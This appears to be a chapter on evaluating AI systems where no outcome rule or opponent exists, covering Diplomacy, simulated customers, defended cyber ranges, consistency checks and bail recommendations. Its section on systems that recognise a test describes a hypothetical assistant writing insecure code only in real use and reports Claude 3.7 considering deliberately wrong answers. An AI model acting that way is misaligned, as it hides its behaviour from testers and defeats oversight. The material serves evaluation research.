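where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose a, Q(a) is the expected score from a, and λ sets how closely the prediction keeps to human habits. Suppose that people keep a certain kind of promise 80% of the time, and that breaking it is worth 0.1 more. If λ = 0.1, the two weights are 0.8 and 0.2 · e ≈ 0.54, so Cicero expects betrayal 40% of the time. If λ = 1, it expects betrayal 22% of the time.

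A tester could in principle use such a model to build an exploiter that searches for the messages that most mislead a given system. But τ comes from records of past conversations rather than from the rules, so errors in τ limit what the exploiter can find.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Cicero against people instead. It played 40 games in an online league in 2022, with 82 human opponents who did not know during the games that one player was a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. It finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

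This result is evidence that Cicero plays well against the members of that league with five-minute negotiations. Bakhtin and colleagues think longer negotiations could be harder for it, since people then discuss plans in more detail. The result also doesn't bound Cicero's exploitability, because nobody played repeated games against it to look for weaknesses, as the two experts had done with SearchBot.

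Later tests of language models mostly replace the human league with a set-up that anyone can rerun. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) has each model play France in 20 matches, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Testing a model cost between $15 and $250, and larger models generally scored higher. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) fills two to five seats with language-model players and runs every arrangement with and without the negotiation phase, which shows whether negotiating helps a model against those particular players.

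Whether it would help against people is uncertain. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) also let people play, in a different conquest game with negotiation. People kept 65.4% of their deals, compared with 70.2% for the standard language-model players. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance, but a system that learned from these models how far to trust others might trust people slightly too much.

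### Automated bargaining contests

Bargaining is much easier to test when every possible agreement has a stated value for each side. Programs have competed this way since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which has included negotiation in Diplomacy. In the usual format, two programs exchange offers until one accepts or time runs out. Each program is given the value of every agreement to itself, but not to the other side.

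Stated values let a tester write an opponent as a short script and calculate the best response to it. Suppose two sides have ten rounds to divide 100 points, and each round of delay reduces the value of any agreement by 10%. In round t, the scripted opponent accepts any offer that leaves it at least 90 − 8t points. A system that makes the smallest acceptable offer in round t therefore earns

(10 + 8t) · 0.9^(t−1)

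A system that settles in round 1 gets 18 points, compared with 35.4 in round 8 and 34.9 in round 10. The best response is therefore to settle in round 8, and settling immediately earns about half the points available. The tester can also reverse the roles by searching for the pattern of demands and concessions that leaves the system with the fewest points, which makes the script an exploiter.

The script responds only to offers. In a salary negotiation, people may find out what they want only while they are talking, or add a new item such as working from home. They may refuse a profitable deal because it seems unfair, or accept a poor one to keep a good relationship. None of this has an agreed point value, so a high score in the contest is evidence that a system can divide items of known value, but very little evidence that it can persuade people.

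Using language models as negotiators adds conversation but does not supply the missing values. *TradeWar* (2026) tests models in a simplified trade negotiation, describes its scope as "bounded, non-predictive" and warns against using it for real policy advice. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that simulations of buyer-seller negotiations mostly measure the agreed price or the profit margin.

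### How a customer service test works

Customer service has the same missing part, and testers fill it with a simulated user. The best-known example is tau-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A task works as follows:

1. The simulated user receives a private instruction that describes the customer, what the customer wants and any constraints.
2. The system under test receives the company's policy and a set of tools, for example for looking up an order or changing a booking. It cannot see the customer's instruction.
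3. The two converse until the customer's request is settled or the conversation fails.
4. A program compares the company's database with the correct final state, and checks that the system's messages contain any information the customer needed.

In one airline task, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. If the instruction specifies an aisle seat and the system books a window seat without asking, the database is wrong and the task fails, even if the conversation was pleasant.

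The tools, the database and the outcome rule are therefore as exact as in a board game. Only the customer's replies are not governed by rules. A language model generates them as an estimate of what a person would write.

### Simulated users compared with people

The choice of model for the customer can change the result considerably. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on the retail tasks with four different simulated users. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so a company could report an improvement of about nine points by changing only the simulated customer.

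Seshadri and colleagues then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those in which GPT-4o never succeeded in five runs with a simulated user to those in which it always did, so the simulated success rate averaged 50% by design. The rate with American participants was close to that overall, at 45.2%, but the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average when compared level by level. People got what they asked for 30.8% of the time in tasks with a simulated success rate of zero, and only 39.0% of the time in those with a simulated rate of 60%.

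Selection may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks that appeared impossible probably weren't.

The fit also depended on who the people were. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 in each group.

| Participants | Average gap from simulated users, in points | Success rate with people |
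|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American dialects could not. Over all ages, their success rates were 50.6% and 39.4%, after allowing for age, education and experience with AI. A company that tested only with simulated users would not learn that its system serves some customers worse, and its estimates would also be least accurate for some of those customers.

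*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest comparison so far. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on all 165 tau-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the system being tested. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose models as users, its success rate was higher, at up to 77.8%. With four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, the rate was lower than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

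The simulated customers wrote differently from real ones. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the role of customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Real customers also gave less information at once and complained more than simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for the systems they test. The study's index combines six measures of similarity on a scale from 0 to 100. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

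Simulated users do better on one of the six measures. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the system's success rates within each group. With GPT-4o as the customer, success rates differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points. The average difference between separate groups of people was 8.1 points, so GPT-4o was nearly as close to people as people were to each other. A simulated user can evidently write unlike a person and still produce roughly the right success rates. Seshadri and colleagues found a larger gap with GPT-4o, possibly because they used fewer tasks, had different participants or tested an older system.

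Telling the model to behave more like a person is not a simple fix. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks, some of its behavior became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its average gap in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

The people in the study also rated each conversation, and their ratings often disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A customer may not notice a wrong database entry, and the check may reject a valid solution, so neither is a complete measure of success. The check is evidence of whether a system updates records correctly, and the ratings are evidence of whether customers are satisfied.

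All these people were playing a role. Someone who has really lost a suitcase may be less patient than a paid participant, so the difference between simulated and real customers could be larger than either study found.

### Customers who give too much away

A simulated user can also fail by not following its own instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured this in September 2026 on 375 tasks from newer versions of tau-bench, which add telecom and banking. It kept GPT-5.5 as the system under test and changed only the simulated user, which plays the customer. A language model wrote about six criteria for each task from the customer's private instruction, then graded every conversation on them. A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulated user meets all of its criteria. This standard is strict, since a simulated user that met each criterion 97% of the time, independently,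 would be faithful in only about 84% of conversations.

| Simulated user | Cost per conversation | System's success rate | Faithful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 cents | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6 cents | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 2.5 cents | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-31B | 1.8 cents | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 1.5 cents | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.4 cents | 64.4% | 59.9% |
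| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.6 cents | 72.0% | 75.2% |

The system's success rate varied by 15.2 points, though the system had not changed. The simulated user had broken an instruction in 24.4% of the conversations in which the system succeeded.

Most often, the simulated user revealed information too early. The instructions tell the customer to wait until the system asks, but one simulated user opened a telecom conversation with its name and phone number. This removes part of the task, because the system is supposed to find out what it needs. The leaks had little effect on the success rate, which Jain and Sandhu found was on average only 4.3 points lower in conversations with a leak. Among successful conversations, the system used about one fewer tool when the customer had leaked information, but received the same score for the easier task.

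This finding also casts some doubt on Zhou and colleagues' explanation of their "easy mode", which attributes the high success rates partly to customers who volunteer information. If volunteered information barely changes whether a system succeeds, the customers' other habits, such as constant cooperation, may matter more. Neither study settles this, because neither changed one habit while keeping the others fixed.

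A rarer fault affects the score far more. When the simulated user abandoned its goal or accepted something its instructions ruled out, the success rate fell by 51.5 points on average. Many of these failures provide little evidence about the system, because the simulated user stopped asking for the right thing. A tester therefore needs to check that the simulated user kept to its goal and instructions before counting a failed conversation against the system.

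The grading is imperfect. The same model wrote and applied the criteria, and only one person audited a sample of them. In the telecom tasks, Jain and Sandhu could check some of the simulated user's actions without a grader. Of 54 conversations in which the simulated user had failed to take a required action, the grader passed 23 on every criterion. A simulated user can also be faithful, in the sense of following its instructions perfectly, without resembling any real person.

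### The case for simulated users

Simulated users are cheap, fast and always available. At the prices above, Gemma-31B can play the customer in all 375 tasks for less than $7, excluding the cost of the system under test. Seshadri and colleagues allowed participants 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, people would need 55 to 63 hours to complete all 375, which is too long for a developer who changes a system every day.

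Simulated users also make it easier to compare systems. If a simulated user is too easy on two systems by about the same amount, both scores are too high but the difference between them is roughly right. Zhou and colleagues defend simulation on these grounds, saying it suits fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. The argument fails when the systems differ in a skill that the simulated user doesn't test. For example, a system that is good at drawing information out of vague customers gains nothing from that skill if every simulated customer explains everything in the first message.

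Simulated users are more useful for testing broad claims about people's behavior than detailed ones. Sun and colleagues had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had language models do the same tasks using descriptions of those people. The simulated shoppers matched the real ones well on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 (1 would be perfect). But only about 2% of the pairs of real and simulated shoppers chose the same product. Simulated shoppers like these might help estimate how many visitors will buy something, but not which products they will choose.

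### How to use one

The first step is to collect conversations with people on a small set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Zhou and colleagues recommend using some of these conversations to improve the simulated user and others, from different people, to check it. The check should report behaviour, success rates and ratings separately, because a simulated user can be accurate on one and poor on another.

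The check also needs a baseline, because people differ from one another. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with the human side of 795 real conversations. It measures how varied their vocabulary is relative to that of human users, and uses language models to judge how human their messages sound. The judges also compare human messages with other human messages, which shows what score a perfect imitation could expect. Even so, scores, and sometimes the ranking of similar models, changed with the judge, so a tester should use more than one.

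The human conversations can also correct the overall result, as real trials correct a driving simulator. Suppose a system succeeds in 78% of 1,000 simulated conversations, and people repeat 100 of the tasks, chosen at random. The system succeeds only with the simulated user in 20 of these tasks and only with the person in 8. Its success rate on this sample is therefore 12 points higher with the simulated user than with people, and subtracting 12 points from 78% gives a corrected estimate of 66%. The margin of error is about 10 points, too wide to tell the system from a rival at 70%. A tester who wants to rank close competitors needs more human conversations, however many simulated ones are available.

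Next, the tester should run several simulated users built on models from different developers and report the full range of results. If the same system ranks first with every simulated user, its lead probably doesn't depend on how one model behaves. But the models may share faults, such as excessive politeness, so consistent results across them cannot replace the comparison with people. The tester should also report each model's exact version and instructions so that others can repeat the test.

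Finally, the tester has to state which claim the results support. Such a test may justify the claim that the system changes bookings correctly for cooperative customers who write standard English. The broader claim that it handles customers well is justified only if people with a range of dialects, ages and moods have tried the system and been satisfied.

A system's failures against simulated users can support firmer conclusions than its successes. If the database shows a refund that the policy forbids, the system has broken the policy, even if no real customer would have written the messages that led to it. A tester can therefore instruct simulated users to be evasive, impatient or dishonest, and keep every conversation that ends in a forbidden action. As with any opponent, a search that finds no failures is weaker evidence. The same caution applies to testing safeguards against misuse,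 because skilled people have often got past defences that stopped automated attackers, although automated attackers can make far more attempts.

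## How to test competence where no opponent can be built

In a customer service test, a language model can play the customer because the tester can still check the booking against a database. Tests in other domains lack something that a simulated user cannot supply, and the tester's alternatives depend on what is missing.

### What is missing in each domain

Advice and persuasion, like couple therapy, have no useful list of moves and no way to compute what each remark leads to. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) traces attempts to write down everyday knowledge for computers back to the Cyc project of 1984. The paper concludes that AI still lacks a general, widely available store of knowledge that people can check. Robotics teams, for example, build the knowledge they need separately for each project.

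No rule determines whether a legal judgement was right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that a court that jails a suspect never learns whether that person would have offended if released. People may also disagree about the right decision, especially when they care about fairness as well as accuracy.

Forecasting usually has a clear rule for deciding whether a forecast was right, but the results come too late. Nobody can use a question about the US Senate in 2035 to grade a system today. Policy advice has the same delay, and a government that adopts one policy never sees what the alternative would have done. A forecast can also change the event it predicts, as when a warning about a bank makes its customers withdraw their money.

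In advanced research, there may be no one who can check the answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage when people can no longer write hard enough questions, confirm the answers or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one. Software that checks formal proofs helps, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question.

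### Network exercises without a defender

Tests of hacking ability come closer to a game. Evaluators put an AI agent in a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, and tell it to break in. The computers carry out every command exactly, and the agent either gains control of a machine or fails. But a real network also has people who notice intruders and respond, and nobody has a computable account of how they do it.

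Current ranges mostly leave these people out. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, stated in July 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

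Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, warn that tests of attack alone leave out the help AI gives to defenders. They also expect passive targets to become so easy that they no longer separate one model from another. In their own exercises, people with 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours, but Claude Code, an AI coding agent, later solved each challenge in under an hour.

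*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a defender by running the same exercises with and without one. Language models played both attacker and defender. The table gives the attacker's results, with the most effective defence in the two smaller exercises.

| Exercise | No defender | AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Network of 6 machines | 100% of targets | 0% |
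| Network of 30 machines | 100% of targets | 0% |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines | None |
| Enterprise scenario | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 |

These results suggest that a score on an undefended range can greatly overstate how well an attack would go on a defended one. They don't give a general correction, because the effect depends on the defender. When a smaller model defended the enterprise network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker again took 11 machines. (Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the smaller model, and others for the company that supplied the last two exercises.)

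The defenders also closed security holes while the attacker was working, so an attacker that captured nothing may have found no way in. Its failure is weak evidence about whether it could hide from a watchful defender. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measures evasion separately. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only 52% of evasion tasks, up from 51%. The progress on undefended networks therefore may not carry over to defended ones.

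A tester who adds a defender must also decide how heavily to penalise its countermeasures. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders over 134 episodes, about 30 for each. A defender called Vejde had the lowest penalty from attacks but the highest from its own countermeasures. A variant of Vejde had the best overall score, largely because its countermeasures incurred a smaller penalty. A tester who weighted the two penalties differently could get a different winner.

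### Consistency checks

When nobody knows the right answer, a tester can still look for answers that contradict each other. The method of Fluri and colleagues needs a rule that connects the right answers to related questions. Whenever the inputs x₁, x₂, … have a relation P, the right answers must have a relation Q. A system f is consistent if

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, a football team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. A system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made at least one mistake, though the check doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

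**Chess positions.** Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human. It gives each position a value from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The value should stay the same when the testers rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling rights, swap the two sides' positions, make the only legal move, or make the move that Leela recommends. The table shows how often two values that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

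| Change to the position | Positions tested | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Make the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Make the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, appearing in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black made that move, Leela put the chance at 0%. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

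As with opponents, a directed search finds more failures than random sampling. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the positions that have produced the largest contradictions. On a version of Leela with more search, it found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did.

To test forecasting, they wrote 380 questions with 1,220 variants and put them to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. For each check, they scored the size of any contradiction from 0 to 1 and called scores above 0.2 strong.

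| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong contradictions | GPT-4, strong contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall and records never get worse over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worst partly because the researchers scored it by the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold. In the first row, the sum of the two probabilities has to differ from 1 by 0.2 to reach it. The rows are therefore better for comparing models than for comparing rules, and both models are long out of date.

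Some contradictions could be random, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. To check, Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions four times. Randomness explained less than 20% of the strong contradictions between answers to reworded questions.

Researchers took the records of 1,560 suspects and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant each one bail. They then made ten altered copies of each record, changing the arrest charge between a misdemeanour and a felony or changing the number of earlier crimes. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. At least one of those two decisions must be wrong, even if nobody knows what the right decision is.

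Access to the model's internals matters here too. In another legal test, a model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction. When the researchers used the model's internals to find the fact it weighted most and reworded that one, half of its "no violation" predictions changed.

**A consistent system can still be wrong.** Even a useless system can pass consistency tests. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance, whatever the conditions, satisfies the first, second and fourth rules in the table. A system that refuses bail to everyone also passes, because it never treats a worse record more leniently.

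A developer can also fix one kind of contradiction without improving the system's judgement. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Some evidence suggests that more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on the rule that P(A) · P(B given A) must equal P(A and B). How well forecasters satisfied this rule was among the consistency measures most strongly correlated with their accuracy. A tester can therefore use this measure as an early indication of accuracy, before the outcomes are known.

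Consistency checks are an option when no rule decides the outcome or when results come too late. They can't replace knowledge of what is true or fair, and they work only if the rules they test hold. For example, if rewording a question slightly changes its meaning, two different answers may both be right.

### Models that set each other problems

Where a computer can find the answers, AI systems can write the questions themselves. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had six language models compete in a tournament of up to 50 rounds. Each round worked as follows:

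1. Each model writes a short program and asks what it will output. It also supplies nine wrong answers.
2. A computer runs the program to find the right answer.
3. The organisers reject a question if the program fails or if it is too similar to the model's earlier questions. The model gets three attempts.
4. All the models answer every accepted question many times, with different wrong answers in a different order each time.
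5. A rating system compares the models' accuracy in pairs and updates their ratings.

The repetition in step 4 continues until the standard deviation of a model's estimated accuracy falls below 0.05. For a model that is right half the time, this takes about 100 answers, since √(0.5 · 0.5/100) = 0.05.

Claude Sonnet 4 came first by a wide margin. Questions written by the four weaker models were enough to rank the two stronger ones, and the order stayed much the same when the stronger models added their own questions. This is possible because the computer finds the answer, so a model can write a question that it can't answer. Claude Haiku 3.5 couldn't reliably answer any of the questions it wrote.

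The tournament also showed differences between models that the ranking doesn't reflect. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked below Claude Sonnet 3.5, but on one question it was right every time and Sonnet was wrong every time. After Gould and colleagues removed the questions that a model wrote but couldn't answer itself, most models did best on their own questions, so a fair tournament needs questions from several developers' models.

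SKATE works around the lack of people who can write hard enough questions, but it cannot replace an outcome rule. Gould and colleagues cite complex legal queries as questions that take a lot of work to verify. If all the models share a weakness, perhaps none will write a question that exposes it. The results also apply only to models that can't run programs, because a model with that tool can get every answer by running the code.

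### Answers that stand until someone refutes them

Checking a 50-page proof may be impossible for a person who could still check one alleged error in it. Marro and colleagues use this difference to test models on mathematics that people may not fully understand:

1. Model A writes a question and its own answer.
2. Model B can object that the question is badly posed or that A's answer is wrong. If the objection holds, the testers drop the question.
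3. B answers the question.
4. A either accepts B's answer or identifies a specific error, such as a counterexample or a step that does not follow.
5. The models can argue for up to five turns each. A panel of other models then votes on the alleged error, and people decide if the panel is not unanimous.

B wins if its answer survives. The testers then estimate each model's strength with a formula similar to the one for Elo ratings:

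chance that B's answer survives = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is how good B is at answering, α is how hard A's questions usually are, and δ is how much harder this question is than A's others. If β exceeds α + δ by 1, B's answer has a 73% chance of surviving. The testers estimate all three numbers from the results, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics, which allowed up to 352 questions and 2,464 answers. People with advanced degrees spent about 90 hours adjudicating, and running the models cost about $2,300. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics competitions. Estimates of the models' strengths based on some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for a simple baseline.

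Models agreed with the human verdicts on alleged errors 87% to 93% of the time, and even GPT-3.5 reached 93%. This suggests that a weak judge can settle narrow points about a much stronger system's work. But the evidence is limited. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a sample of about 61 claims. The human adjudicators could also consult language models, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

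The method doesn't require anyone who can check a whole answer, but it does require a domain in which mistakes leave specific, checkable evidence. An invented court case in a legal brief leaves such evidence, but an unduly harsh criminal sentence doesn't. Even in mathematics, an answer that nobody refutes may be wrong. Only the question's author examines each answer, so if A wrote the question and B makes a mistake that A shares, A won't catch it.

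### Searching for hard questions

A tester who has a set of questions can use a language model to write harder ones. In Brown and colleagues' procedure, the system under test first answers the existing set. An evaluator model reads some of its right and wrong answers, often with the reasoning behind them. The evaluator then suggests a possible weakness and writes a question to test for it. A third model, the judge, rejects questions that are wrong, too easy or off topic, and a separate check removes near-duplicates. The evaluator uses the results to write its next question.

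In law, the questions were about the meaning of clauses in merger agreements, and the search found that the systems were weak on, for example, clauses with several exceptions. In forecasting, the evaluator looked for contradictions, and the systems' inconsistency scores were twice as high on the new questions as on the originals. The scores also depended on the evaluator. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.33 on questions written by Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.62 on questions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

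The main danger is that a question looks hard because its official answer is wrong. The judge rejected 40% to 70% of the proposed questions in most domains, so errors were evidently common. Brown and colleagues asked 20 people to check 20 questions that the judge had passed. For each question, a majority agreed with the judge, though pairs of people agreed with each other only 71% of the time on average. By the 3/n rule, 20 successes still allow an error rate of up to 15%. These questions also came from a set about common misconceptions, so the result is weak evidence that the legal questions were valid.

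Adaptive search makes up for the lack of an opponent that computes a system's worst case. It can't replace an outcome rule, because a judge's opinion still decides which answers are right. Each failure would also need to be weighted by how likely its question is in practice, as in simulated traffic, but nobody knows those likelihoods.

### Experts as adversaries

A tester who uses human experts as adversaries gives each one the same access, a fixed number of hours, and a written description of what counts as a failure. A different expert then confirms each failure without knowing who found it.

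Brown and colleagues report that a single test question by a leading expert can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At $500 each, the 352 questions in the mathematics tournament would cost $176,000. Sperisen and colleagues describe network exercises with active defenders as much more complex and expensive to build than those without, and say the results depend on the defenders' skill.

This dependence also makes the tests hard to repeat. Another team may be better or worse, and the same team will recognise an attack that it has seen before. If a system's results improve from one year to the next, the tester can't be sure whether the system or the experts changed. A complete record of every attempt helps, because the tester can repeat them on the new version, but the developer may have fixed only the faults that those attempts exposed.

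Experts may also miss a lot. In Diplomacy, two of the world's best players found much less of one program's weakness than a trained exploiter did. A tester can estimate how much experts have missed by giving two teams the same system and keeping them apart. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m in common, then the total number of faults is roughly

n₁ · n₂ / m

Two teams can test the system separately and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch. If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 12 · 10/4 = 30. The teams have found 18 different faults, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults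 and miss the hard ones.

Experts can test a system without a list of possible moves, and their judgement can partly replace a missing rule for deciding outcomes. But they cannot search as widely as a program, and if they disagree about what counts as a failure, their findings won't establish whether the system is competent.

### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it does in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the importance of this assumption with a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant has bad goals and would deliberately write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If such an assistant behaved the same way in tests, its chance of passing 1,000 of them would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A clean record would therefore reduce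 the odds of bad goals from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

If the assistant can recognise tests and writes insecure code only in real use, it will pass every test, just as a safe assistant would. Passing therefore leaves the odds even, however many tests the company runs. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which Claude 3.7 worked out that it was being tested and considered giving wrong answers on purpose, but gave the right ones in the end.

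Testers can reduce this problem by making test cases look like ordinary work. This is easier to do with a bail file than with a simulated break-in at a military network.

### Choosing tests for an AI that drafts bail recommendations

Suppose a court wants an AI system to read each defendant's file and draft a recommendation to release or detain. A judge then makes the decision.

The behaviour of released defendants provides only part of the missing outcome rule. Suppose that judges released 600 of 1,000 past defendants, and that the system would have released 700, including 500 of the same people. The court knows that 50 of those 500 missed their hearings. It doesn't know what the other 200 would have done, because judges detained them. The share of the system's 700 who would have missed a hearing could therefore be anywhere from 7% (50/700) to 36% (250/700).

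The tester should therefore divide the job into narrower claims and choose a test for each:

| Competence claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the file accurately | Other models look for specific errors, and a lawyer checks each one against the file | A wrong charge, a missing conviction or an invented legal rule |
| Applies fixed rules correctly | Models set problems about custody time limits, and a program computes the answers | A wrong date |
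| Treats similar files alike | Consistency checks | A more lenient recommendation for a worse record |
| Copes with unusual files | A model searches for difficult files, and lawyers confirm that they are realistic | An error that the lawyers confirm |
| Decides much as judges do | Two panels of judges decide the same files separately | The system agrees with the panels less than they agree with each other |

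The consistency checks should come first, because they take little effort and a bad result may make the other tests unnecessary. The tester could draw 1,000 past files at random and make ten altered copies of each, giving some a longer criminal record or a more serious charge and changing only the wording or the defendant's name in others. The tester should also submit some unchanged files several times to see how much the recommendations vary by chance, and mix all the copies with ordinary files so that the system is less likely to detect the test.

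If the system had the 5% failure rate that Fluri and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo, about 50 of the 1,000 files would reveal a contradiction. If none do, the tester can use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 0.3% of similar files would fail these checks. That figure doesn't cover changes the tester never tried. The tester should then search for harder cases and report any failures separately.

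The judges' panels need the most time from experts, so the tester might limit them to 100 files. If the two panels agree on 75 of these, a system that agrees with each panel on about 75 matches the judges about as often as they match each other. This would support the claim that the system decides much as judges do, but it would not show that the decisions are fair, because the judges may share a bias, which the system may have learned from their past decisions.

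If the court adopts the system, judges should write down their own decision before reading the system's draft. Otherwise the draft may influence them, and their agreement with it will be weaker evidence that the system's recommendations are sound.
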